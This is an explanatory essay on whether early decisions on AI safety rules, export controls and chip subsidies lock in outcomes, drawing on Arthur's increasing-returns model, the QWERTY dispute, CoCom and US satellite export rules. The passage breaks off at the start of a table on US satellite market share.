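# The long-run consequences of early decisions on AI safety rules, technology exports and chip subsidies

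## What is being decided now, and what would it mean for a decision to last?

Technology policy is the set of laws, regulations, agreements and payments through which governments influence who develops a technology, who may buy it and on what conditions. Since about 2020, governments have been especially active in three areas: safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI), export controls on drones and AI chips, and subsidies for semiconductor plants. Many analysts think the earliest choices in these areas will matter most, because later governments, firms and investors will have to work around them. Social scientists use the term path dependence for a process in which earlier choices make later ones easier or harder, or more or less likely. Lock-in is the strong form, in which leaving the chosen path is so difficult or expensive that almost no one will do it. It is not yet clear whether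 today's rules show either, and the answer depends partly on the type of rule and who has the power to change it.

### Who issues the rules, and who can change them

An export control bars firms and individuals from sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad without a government licence. Each licence covers a particular transaction, and the issuing agency can refuse it. In the United States, the Department of Commerce licenses dual-use items (with both civilian and military uses), the Department of State licenses munitions, and the Treasury administers restrictions based on sanctions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

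Only "a relatively small percentage" of American exports need a licence application, according to *Part 730*, the opening part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's export regulations. An exporter may need a licence because of the item and its destination, the buyer, the intended use, or an embargo on a whole country. But the regulations cover more than the word "export" suggests. An engineer who explains controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has legally exported it. The regulations also apply to foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content or are the direct product of certain American technology, so a decision in Washington can change what factories in other countries make and buy.

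A technical standard specifies how a product should work or how engineers should test it. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes such guidance. A joint committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, works on standards for AI. Compliance is usually voluntary until a law, a contract or a large customer requires it.

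AI safety rules require developers to address the risks of their models, for example by testing them before release or reporting the results. Legislatures can impose these duties by law, as the European Union did with the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021. Other versions are not legally binding, such as the ethical principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the pledges companies sign at summits.

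An industrial subsidy is public money (a grant, a cheap loan, a tax credit) for a firm that builds what the government wants. A legislature approves the money, and an agency distributes it on agreed terms. For American chip plants, that agency is the Commerce Department's CHIPS Program Office.

The legal forms behind these instruments differ a good deal in how easily somebody can undo them.

| Legal form | Example | How it changes |
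|---|---|---|
| Statute | US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The legislature passes another act, or lets a temporary one expire |
| Executive order | President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI | A later president rescinds it |
| Agency rule | The Commerce Control List of dual-use items | The agency publishes a new rule |
| Informal arrangement between states | Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, which covers missiles and large drones | Members agree on new terms, and each government then amends its own rules |
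| Voluntary pledge | New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments | A signatory withdraws or stops complying |

Agencies can change rules quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), which corrected and clarified its controls on advanced chips, took effect on April 4, though the public had until April 29 to comment. Arms controls face even fewer procedural requirements. Under ATF's *§ 447.54 Administrative procedures inapplicable*, a regulation of the US firearms bureau, the ordinary federal rule-making requirements do not apply to functions under section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act.

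Informal arrangements do not bind exporters directly. The governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which keeps a common list of dual-use goods, agreed on changes to that list in 2015. The US Bureau of Industry and Security applied them to the American list through its rule *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (September 2016). Casey (2023), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, also covers more recent attempts by small groups of like-minded states to coordinate controls.

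Legal form is a poor guide to how long a policy lasts, though. The Export Administration Act of 1979, the American statute behind export controls on dual-use goods, expired in 2001. Presidents declared a national emergency and used emergency powers to keep the controls running until Congress replaced the statute in 2018. The Congressional Research Service notes that the new statute has no expiry date.

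### The claim and the people who make it

The strongest version of the claim is that the governments that first set terms for a new technology determine, for decades, who leads in it and what everyone else regards as proper conduct. On this view, firms design products around the early rules, investors build where the early money is, and other governments copy the text. After some years, switching to a different arrangement, even a better one, is so expensive that almost no one will do it. Countries that arrive late must follow terms they did not help write.

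The Trump administration asserts much of this. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 starts from the premise that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and will also gain broad economic and military benefits. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an edition of the plan annotated by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, includes the passage. Under the plan, whose text is available in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, American officials are to help industry export the country's full range of AI technology (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American alliance. The administration hopes to turn America's present lead into "an enduring global alliance". In the White House (2025) press release on the plan, Secretary of State Marco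 Rubio spoke of ensuring that the world "continues to run on American technology".

The introduction to the plan offers no evidence that size lets a country set standards. Its one historical comparison, to the space race, is about winning and has little to do with setting rules. Elsewhere in the plan, the administration complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape facial recognition standards through international bodies, which suggests that participation in those bodies may matter in addition to market size. The administration also warns that countries unable to buy American AI will turn to rivals. That is a reason to act early, but it also implies that buyers still have a choice.

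Iluobe and Selvan (2026) make a similar prediction from the perspective of latecomers. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, they argue that the frameworks governments are now establishing will shape AI "for decades", and that African states risk "governance dependency", in which rules made elsewhere govern African systems without reflecting African priorities. They note that only one African country takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes. They draw on national AI strategies and 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026. This evidence supports their finding that African governments talk far more about AI's opportunities than about its longer-term risks, but it cannot show that foreign frameworks will persist. They assume that persistence, and describe it as lasting "decades" in the introduction but only "years to come" in the discussion.

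Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, gives more reason to expect early decisions to last. Nobody can forecast which AI rules governments will need, and in a sudden crisis officials tend to use existing institutions and legal texts because creating new ones takes longer. The design of an early institution therefore constrains or speeds up whatever comes later, and a decision not to create one has similar effects. But Stix also accepts that adding a new institution is sometimes easier than changing an old one. If so, governments can work around a badly designed body, though with some duplication, and the lock-in is weaker than it first appears.

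*Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) treats AI as a critical juncture, a short period in which several outcomes are possible and small choices have large later effects. Nagar and Eaves expect national institutions to diverge most if AI capabilities grow fast and stay concentrated in a few countries. If the technology improves slowly and spreads widely, governments have time to learn from one another and early differences matter less. On this view, the importance of a decision taken now depends on how fast AI improves and how widely it spreads, and policymakers cannot check forecasts of either when they decide.

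### Advantage and norms

The Action Plan conflates two things that may last, strategic advantages and norms. A strategic advantage is a lasting lead over rivals in capability, market share or leverage. A norm is a shared expectation about what states or firms ought to do, whether or not a law requires it. A country can lose its lead in a technology while others keep using its test procedures, or keep its lead while the rest of the world adopts someone else's rules.

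The doubts about advantage are more concrete. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for a lead that disappears so quickly. These figures weaken the case for any policy that relies on a lasting gap between models. They are less relevant to market share or control of chip-making equipment, where a lead may shrink at a different rate, and they don't bear on norms. Abiri still expects governance decisions made now to have very large consequences.

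Pursuing an advantage can also get in the way of a norm. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the CNAS commentators, sees a tension between calling publicly for American "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. He writes that foreign governments already worry about their dependence on American cloud providers, and he expects partnerships that protect their sovereignty to work better than outright dependence. If he is right, the size of the American ecosystem could push some governments towards separate standards.

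### Three strengths of the claim

People who say a decision will last may mean only that the rule will survive. This is the easiest meaning to check and often the least interesting, because a text can stay in force, or at least in print, with little to support it. In the July 2025 copy of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security still described them as designed primarily to implement the act of 1979, which Congress had repealed seven years earlier. A policy's substance can also survive without its text. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress then dropped. The Action Plan includes an instruction to weigh a state's AI rules when awarding federal AI money, and Chilukuri reads this as an attempt to get a similar effect by other means.

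A decision can also last in a stronger sense, if its effects continue after it is repealed. The AI Diffusion Framework may be a small example. The Biden administration proposed these worldwide rules on access to AI chips in January 2025, and the Trump administration had rescinded them by July. Janet Egan, another of the CNAS commentators, wrote that the framework had provoked a backlash among allies, and that the United States would need sustained diplomatic and commercial work to rebuild its reputation as a reliable technology partner. This is one analyst's judgement and she offers no measurement, but it illustrates how distrust can outlast the rule that caused it.

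The strongest version is lock-in proper, where reversal is practically impossible. It needs much better evidence than the other two, such as a case in which a government or a large firm seriously wanted to change course but found that the losses would be too great. A rule's age is not enough, because a rule that nobody has tried to remove may suit everyone. Much writing on AI governance does not keep the versions distinct. Iluobe and Selvan, for instance, call established arrangements "difficult to reverse", which could mean only that reversal would take a few years and some money.

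### Three tests

*Did the effect outlast the original reason?* If a rule's original purpose still holds, that purpose is enough to explain why the rule survives. American export controls after the Second World War are a harder case. Congress gave the president power over exports of military equipment in 1940 and extended it to civilian goods during the war. After the war, its declared policy was to end such emergency powers, but it kept this one for limited periods because heavy foreign demand for American goods threatened to raise prices at home. By 1949 the Cold War had added another reason, and a new act listed foreign policy and national security as purposes alongside the domestic economy. The act was due to expire in 1951, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the Korean War and other Cold War concerns led Congress to renew it, largely without amendment, for almost twenty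 years. The controls outlasted the war and the shortages, but by then there were new reasons for them, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier powers contributed to the Cold War system. They may have made it easier to build, or Congress might have built much the same system without them.

Reversing a policy can be much harder than repealing its text, so an estimate that covers only the repeal will make almost any policy look reversible. Officials can amend some agency rules in a few weeks. But a foreign air force that has bought drones from a new supplier also has that supplier's spare parts and trained operators, and it may not come back when the original seller relaxes its export policy. A half-built chip plant will still be there after a legislature cancels the subsidy. Reversal also depends on who would bear the losses, since a few firms facing large losses may oppose a change more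 effectively than a public that would gain a little can support it.

Judging a decision's effect requires an estimate of what would probably have happened without it. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers look for similar places that chose differently. Nagar and Eaves take an example from *Why Nations Fail*, a book by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The Black Death killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europe's population and made labour scarce. Lords in Eastern Europe capped wages and serfdom grew stronger, while in the West wages rose and feudalism weakened. But the two regions already had somewhat different institutions before the plague, so the caps may have been as much a result of that difference as a cause of what followed. Any judgement of the Action Plan faces the same problem. The United States already led in data-centre construction, computing hardware and models when the administration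 published it, according to the text in AGORA. If American standards are in general use in the 2030s, that earlier lead may explain the result better than anything officials decided in 2025.

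## How can an early rule outlast the reasons for it?

A country that leads in a technology may end up setting the standards for it, but this doesn't explain why the lead lasts, and many early leads disappear. In the 1980s the economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur explained why some grow instead. Their explanation rests largely on increasing returns, which means that a choice becomes more attractive as more people or states make it. They wrote mainly about machines and technical standards. Political scientists later applied the idea to laws and agencies, and it fits some features of politics much better than others.

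More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, a gauge that has outlasted the reason for choosing it. In *Path Dependence*, a survey of the literature, the economic historian Douglas Puffert traces it to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with it there and kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Most engineers since then have preferred a wider gauge. None of the original equipment is still in use, but railways almost never replace track and rolling stock at the same time, so each new part has to fit the old ones. A new line is also more valuable if trains can run between it and neighbouring lines.

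### A model of two competing technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) provides the standard model. People who need new equipment arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between two options, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person's payoff depends on that preference and on how many earlier arrivals chose the same option. Nobody switches afterwards.

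Suppose that some people prefer option A and others prefer option B. Each person values her favourite at 10 and the other option at 8, and adds 1 to an option's value for every earlier adopter. The first person chooses her favourite. If that is A, a second person who prefers B values B at 10 and A at 9, so she chooses B. If A gets two adopters ahead, the options are worth the same to someone who prefers B, and we assume she chooses B. If A gets three ahead, she chooses A. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead keeps growing and B never catches up.

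| A's lead | Gain from choosing A, for people who like A | Gain from choosing B, for people who like B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 (a tie) | 5/6 |
| 3 | 5 | −1 | 1 |

The chances in the last column follow from how the lead changes. Until one option is three ahead, each new adopter moves A's lead up or down by one with equal probability, so A's chance of winning at any lead is the average of its chances one step up and one step down. That chance is 0 when A is three behind and 1 when A is three ahead, so it rises by one sixth with each step. At a lead of x, it is (x + 3)/6. One early adopter of A raises its chance from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second raises it to 5/6. On average, the contest ends after nine adopters.

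These fractions depend slightly on the rule for ties. In an online technical note, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, people toss a coin when the options are equal. Under that rule, the first adopter has slightly more influence, and A's chance rises to 5/7.

The first adopter has this influence only because she came first. She need not be important or well informed, and her option need not be better. An observer who knew everyone's preferences and payoffs, but not the order in which they chose, could not predict which option would win.

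*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, compares this with falling returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as it spreads, because the best dam sites go first. In that case adopters move towards whichever option is behind, each option ends up with about half the market, and the order in which adopters arrive makes no difference in the long run. Even when returns rise, both technologies may survive if the gains level off early enough. So anyone who predicts lock-in needs evidence that returns are increasing and will keep increasing for some time, not just evidence that a choice came early.

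In the model, the subsidy needed to reverse a lead also grows with the lead. When A leads by three, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would bring people who prefer B back to B. When A leads by 20, the subsidy has to exceed 18, and each further adopter of A raises that threshold by 1. Arthur concluded that small subsidies have no effect after lock-in, and that a subsidy large enough to work may drive out the leading technology instead. A government that wants both technologies to survive therefore has a very narrow range of subsidies to choose from.

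Nothing in the worked example makes the result inefficient, since half the population would have preferred the other option whichever one won. Arthur's second case, which Puffert also sets out, is more troubling. Everyone has the same preferences. A is worth 10 at the start and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. The two would be worth the same after thirty adopters each, and after ninety each, B would be worth 31 and A 19. But the first person to arrive takes A, as does everyone after her, so nobody discovers how valuable B could have become.

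It is hard to judge a winning technology by its later performance, because that performance partly reflects the investment it received after winning. Arthur's example is the car engine. Petrol gained a small lead over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better, and manufacturers then improved petrol engines for decades. He cites a 1970 NASA study which found that a steam system could weigh about the same as a conventional car's and cost no more in fuel. Comparing a modern petrol engine with a steam engine from 1900 would mostly show which one had received the investment.

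These results depend on strong assumptions. In Arthur's model, adopters cannot wait, they ignore what later adopters may do, and nobody owns or promotes either technology. Governments that write technology rules, by contrast, watch one another, subsidise their own firms and lobby for their preferred standards. The fractions in the table illustrate how a small early difference can grow, but they are not estimates of what a real policy could achieve.

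### From technologies to rules

The political scientist Pierson (2000) argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that politics is even more prone to increasing returns than markets are. He began with four conditions that Arthur had identified for technologies, all of which have counterparts in regulation. The first is set-up costs, which favour the existing rule because a firm that has built a compliance department for one licensing system would have to pay again for another. The second is learning, because officials and firms become better at working with the existing rule. The third is coordination. A safety test is worth more to a developer if foreign regulators and customers accept the same one. The fourth is expectations, since firms prepare for the standard they think will win and so help it to win.

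Pierson took much of this from the economic historian Douglass North, who argued that people adapt to whatever their institutions reward. If the rules make piracy profitable, North observed, people will invest in becoming good pirates. Over some years, people who specialize in working under a rule build up skills and contacts that would lose value without it. They then have a reason to defend the rule even if it no longer serves its original purpose.

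Agencies can also gain a stake in keeping a rule. Stix, who applies Pierson's argument to AI, expected the EU's AI Act to lead to new bodies for testing, certifying and inspecting AI systems. Once such bodies have trained staff and paying clients, a reform that makes their tests unnecessary will meet organised resistance.

In politics, unlike in Arthur's model, a group that wins office can use it to change the rules in its own favour, which makes the next victory easier. Pierson thinks a small difference in power can widen in this way until the weaker side no longer expects to win and open conflict stops. Such persistence is hard to detect from outside, because the opponents of an unchallenged rule may have given up.

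Short time horizons also protect existing rules, because the drawbacks of changing course usually come at once, while the benefits go to whoever holds office later. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, the American public pension system. Stockman replied that he had no interest in spending political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

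Some persistence is deliberate. The political scientist Terry Moe, whom Pierson quotes, argued that the designers of an agency often make it hard for anyone to control, including themselves, so that their opponents cannot take it over after the next election. A legal obstacle such as a two-thirds vote requirement makes repeal as hard in the first year as in the fiftieth, whereas increasing returns should make repeal harder as more people come to rely on the rule. Pierson reasonably treats legal obstacles as reinforcing increasing returns, but a researcher who finds an old rule still has to work out which of the two kept it in place.

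Pierson's article is mostly argument. One of its few counts comes from Theda Skocpol, who followed 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than one per cent of the population (or half that share, for associations open to one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it at the end of the twentieth century. Pierson regards this as strong evidence of persistence, and notes that an association can drop below one per cent and still be very large. However, 21 of the 40 did not stay at that size for fifty years. Skocpol's list also includes only associations that became very large, so it cannot show how often early organisations fail.

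### What repeal can undo

Arthur's adopters have no way to agree on a change together, but a government can decide on one and enforce it. Pierson accepts this in a footnote, citing Britain's shift to metric measures. No shopkeeper gains much by being the first to sell in kilograms, but a law can require everyone to switch at the same time. He calls it a modest case, because switching was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting people to do it together. He is much less confident that governments will be able or willing to act where switching is expensive.

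Repeal works better when a rule persists because everyone follows it than when it persists because of investments already made. If developers use an official test procedure only because everyone else does, they will stop using it once a legislature withdraws it.

Early decisions can also provoke a reaction. Pierson notes that a step in one direction sometimes produces movement in another, but he leaves such cases out of his definition of path dependence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises forecasts of AI's effects on society for a similar omission. In the two scenarios he examines most closely, every feedback strengthens the trend. He counts lock-in among the social mechanisms that will shape AI, but expects that some trajectories will branch or reverse. A strict export control, for example, may lead a buyer to develop its own supply. The control would then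 have a lasting effect, but to the buyer's advantage.

### Timing and ignorance

A critical juncture, such as the one Nagar and Eaves see in AI, explains only how a lasting outcome began. Pierson separates the juncture from whatever makes its results last. In Europe, he writes, major historical conflicts divided societies, political parties formed along the divisions, and the parties then sustained themselves through their organisation and their voters' expectations. Without such a mechanism, there would be little reason to call the original conflict critical. But a small event at the right moment can also set a lasting path, and people may not notice it at the time.

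In Arthur's model, the critical juncture is the period before either option leads by three adopters. During that period, one extra adopter shifts the odds by a sixth, but afterwards an extra adopter has no effect. Historians can identify such a period once they know how it ended. Anyone who calls the present a critical juncture is forecasting that returns will increase and that today's choices will be hard to reverse.

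The political theorist Langdon Winner wrote in 1980 that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. Their choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and habit, and "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes once the initial commitments are made". Leach (2026) quotes this passage in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* to explain a study of six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry.

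The choice of witnesses matters because some people have less say than others in early decisions. One of Winner's own examples, which Leach retells, is the mechanical tomato harvester developed by researchers at the University of California. The machine suited large farms that could afford it, and the tomato industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Farm workers had no part in the decision while it was still open, and by the time an organisation representing them sued university officials for spending tax money on the machine, it was in wide use.

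Winner's advice is hard to follow because people usually don't know at the beginning what they are choosing. David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say how. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so much a part of the economy that controlling it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Arthur's second case has the same problem. B's advantage would appear only after thirty people had chosen it, so a regulator who watched the first few adopters would have good reason to support A.

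The dilemma does not settle whether to make rules early or wait. People use it to argue for early rules, because control is easy at that stage, and also for delay, because early rules rest on guesses. The case for acting early is strong only if the technology will become hard to change. In a field with constant or falling returns, a government loses little by waiting. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known (its option value) also depends on whether the technology will become hard to change.

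### The dispute over QWERTY

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which economists have argued about since David published his account in 1985. In 1873 Christopher Sholes was trying to stop his typewriter from jamming and, according to Arthur, arranged the letters so that the type bars for most words came up from different directions. The design that jammed soon went out of use. But in David's account, as Puffert summarises it, typing schools and manuals first taught eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY machines. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the keyboard that offices had. Few people adopted the rival layout that August Dvorak introduced in the 1930s, although experiments appeared to show that it was much better. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into de facto standardization on the wrong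 system".

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. They showed that the experiments behind the strongest claims for the Dvorak keyboard were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at two to six per cent at most. On the evidence they preferred, retraining a typist could never pay. They also objected to the broader conclusion that people drew from the story. *Typing Errors*, published in *Reason* in 1996, says nobody disputes that some things last. It objects to the "juicy version" of the theory, which holds that we get stuck with choices that are no longer appropriate, and that we therefore cannot trust markets.

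In a 1995 article, Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees by its effect on efficiency. In the first, history determines the outcome but no better one was available, as when a country happens to drive on the left. In the second, people regret a choice with hindsight, but they could not have known better at the time or could not now change course at an acceptable cost. In the third, people keep an inferior arrangement that they could have avoided, or could still replace at a net gain. Liebowitz and Margolis knew of no proven example of the third degree. They argued that it is very rare because whoever owns the better option can profit by promoting it. In Arthur's second case, for example, the owner of B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later.

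Puffert, who has written in support of path dependence, accepts part of each side's argument about keyboards. The claim that switching would cost more than it is worth appears to stand. Donald Norman, a specialist in ergonomics, estimates that QWERTY is about ten per cent less efficient than the alternatives, well short of the figures David had cited (Arthur had repeated a report of 35 per cent). David's central claim, that history decided which keyboard we use, still has some support. It is unclear who trained the early typists. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that manufacturers could have taught customers to use other keyboards, but did not show that any had done so when touch typing was new.

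Their argument about foresight is weaker outside markets because it relies on property rights, patents and investors willing to wait for a return. Pierson replied that nobody can patent a better legislature or buy shares in a better export-control system, so the correction they describe has no obvious equivalent in politics. He also argued that an error nobody could have avoided is still worth explaining, though he accepted that the explanation may do little to help a policymaker.

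The three degrees also measure only efficiency. Puffert points out that they ignore how gains are divided between winners and losers, which is a serious gap when the question is strategic advantage. Two rival standards, one favouring American firms and the other Chinese firms, might serve the world equally well. Liebowitz and Margolis would count the outcome as first-degree path dependence, with nothing to correct, but both governments would still care a great deal about which standard won.

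British coal wagons come close to third-degree path dependence, and regulation helped keep them in use. In the mid-nineteenth century the mines owned the wagons, which suited both them and the railways, and the government gave wagon owners legal rights to protect them from exploitation by the railways. By the early twentieth century the wagons were too small and in poor condition, but the railways still had to carry them at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. Puffert reports estimates by the historian Peter Scott that larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent. Van Vleck has defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from them.

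No railway could gain much by acting alone, because the savings came only after most of the old wagons had gone. After the Second World War the government nationalised both the mines and the railways, and the small wagons were soon being phased out. The rule had outlasted its reason by decades before a political decision removed it. Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the ownership rules earlier, so it is uncertain whether Liebowitz and Margolis would have to accept this as the avoidable error they thought nobody had found.

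## What did earlier export controls leave behind?

Governments have ended or relaxed several large export controls on advanced technology, so researchers can see what remained afterwards. Three are well documented: the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, the American rule that treated commercial satellites as weapons, and the American limits on encryption exports.

### CoCom's growing list

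The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in 1949. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, seventeen countries in all by 1989. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, *Texas National Security Review*, 2025) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement". Like the later MTCR, it never became a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet-bloc trade. Officials met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of technologies that members would not sell, including computers, telecommunications systems, metalworking machinery and power-generating equipment. A related body, ChinCom, did the same for sales to China. A member could ask for an exception to sell a listed item by showing that the item had lost its military significance or was unlikely to have a military use.

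CoCom's members meant the embargo to be narrow, and during the 1960s it was. Lind and Mastanduno write that it grew partly because Soviet civilian and military industry overlapped, so American officials kept finding military uses for civilian goods. In 1976 a Defense Department panel under Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that the know-how for designing and making products mattered more than the products themselves. The department then listed fifteen broad areas of critical technology, such as software, sensors and computer networking. The panel also wanted controls on computers for ordinary commercial use, because it thought these would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology.

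Foreign policy was another reason, since Presidents Carter and Reagan used export controls to respond to Soviet conduct, including the invasion of Afghanistan and the trial of a dissident. The third was domestic politics. Members of Congress who distrusted détente publicised cases in which Western trade seemed to have helped the Soviet army. In 1979, for example, trucks from the Kama River plant, which used Western equipment, turned up in Afghanistan. Officials learned that leaving an item on the list was safer than removing it. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that, according to *The Economist*, anybody could buy "at a thousand different places".

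But as the list grew, so did the number of exceptions, which reached thousands a year during the détente of the 1970s. The Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped it improve its missile guidance. When the United States asked for more exceptions, its allies did too, and some ignored the rules altogether.

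CoCom does not fit Arthur's model of increasing returns well, because each firm that refuses to sell under an embargo leaves more business for firms that will. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had turned Soviet buyers away until it learned that French firms were selling them similar equipment. It then joined Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, in supplying computer-controlled milling machines to the Soviet Union. The Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers, as American analysts discovered in 1987.

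The Soviet Union also stole a great deal of Western technology. In 1963 the KGB set up a directorate to acquire it, and by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were collecting it around the world, some sixty of them from the consulate near Silicon Valley. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through intelligence operations.

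The United States sometimes tried to make its allies comply. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington imposed sanctions that also applied to European firms working on a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, complained that "we have been deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts, and President Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982.

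### Did CoCom slow the Soviet Union?

Theft on this scale shows that restricted technology got past the embargo, but also that the embargo had some effect, since a country that can buy microchips openly has little need to steal them. The economist Philip Hanson, whose 1981 book Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years.

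The Defense Department later calculated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Mountain's much smaller figure, for a date near the start of that period, is hard to reconcile with this. Both sources also had an interest in the answer. Mountain was defending a policy he ran, and the department wanted tighter controls, so it had reason to emphasise the damage from leaks. The two estimates make a delay of a few years in electronics plausible but don't establish its length.

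It is even harder to judge what the Soviet Union would have done without CoCom. The Soviet chemical industry, which Hanson studied, offers a rough comparison because it did receive large amounts of Western technology and equipment. It became dependent on imports and did not catch up. Soviet managers had quotas to meet, and a new process could make them fall short. Managers in one plant made British exporters expand the instruction "open valve A" to say that the operator should use both hands and turn it three times anticlockwise. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economic system held the country back more than CoCom did. This seems right for the economy as a whole, but chemicals are an imperfect guide to microchips, where a delay of even two or three years could matter to a weapons designer.

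CoCom's members disbanded the export-control committee in 1994, less than three years after the breakup of the Soviet Union, its main target. Disbanding it was easy because no treaty required members to keep it, exporters wanted the trade, and few people had made investments that depended on the committee's survival.

In 1996 CoCom's former members founded the Wassenaar Arrangement with other states, including Russia, once the main target of CoCom's embargo. The arrangement kept CoCom's common list but little of its discipline. It names no target countries, and each of its 42 participants decides for itself whether to approve a sale. Participants mainly use it to exchange information about exports. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Russia has obstructed updates to the lists and used the shared information for intelligence gathering.

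An American rule from the same period, under which the United States claims control over certain foreign-made goods, has kept more of its force. It dates from 1959 and now covers chips for China. The rule has outlasted the Soviet Union, and later governments found new reasons to keep it, as they did with the American export powers of the 1940s.

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons for controls on China: control lists grow, the target finds ways around the controls, and allies disagree over enforcement. They expect controls to weaken over time, which counts against the view that an early control can secure a lead for decades. They also think conditions are worse for controls today. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most ten per cent of CoCom countries' trade, whereas China is a leading customer of most of the countries that would have to enforce the controls, and its firms are much better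 than Soviet ones at absorbing foreign technology. They therefore advise against creating a new CoCom, which would force allies to choose between the United States and China.

### American satellites as munitions

In CoCom's last years, the United States controlled communications satellites more strictly than any other country. Its partners treated them as dual-use goods, but the United States kept them on its munitions list, under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy* describes a long dispute between the State and Commerce Departments over which should license them. President George H. W. Bush ordered dual-use items off the munitions list in 1990, partly to match CoCom's list. The State Department gave up control of some satellites in 1992, and President Clinton transferred the rest to the Commerce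 Department in 1996.

That decision lasted less than three years. Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites had failed in January 1995 and February 1996, and insurers wanted to know why. Engineers from the satellites' manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped the Chinese with the analysis. A congressional committee found that the companies had passed missile design information to China without a licence. Loral later paid $20 million to settle the charges, and Boeing, which had acquired Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million. In 1998 Congress passed a law that returned all satellites and their parts to the munitions list from 15 March 1999. But the offences mainly concerned the rocket, as *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020) points out, and the Commerce Department's satellite licence had never covered rocket data.

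The law also took away the president's power to move satellites off the list again. According to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), satellites and their parts were the only dual-use goods that Congress required the government to treat as weapons. Three attempts in Congress to loosen the rule, in 2000, 2001 and 2004, failed. The rule lasted because of a legal obstacle of the kind Pierson described, so increasing returns are not needed to explain it.

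### How far did the American share fall?

Many in Washington thought the rule had given business to Europe. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market* (2012), for example, states that the rule limited American exports and encouraged foreign rivals to take market share from American companies. Published figures for the loss vary widely, mainly because they count different things. Most come from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which used industry revenue and government launch records. Two more come from The Space Review's essay *The effects of export control on the space industry* (January 2006).

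| Source | What it counts | US share before the rule | US share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
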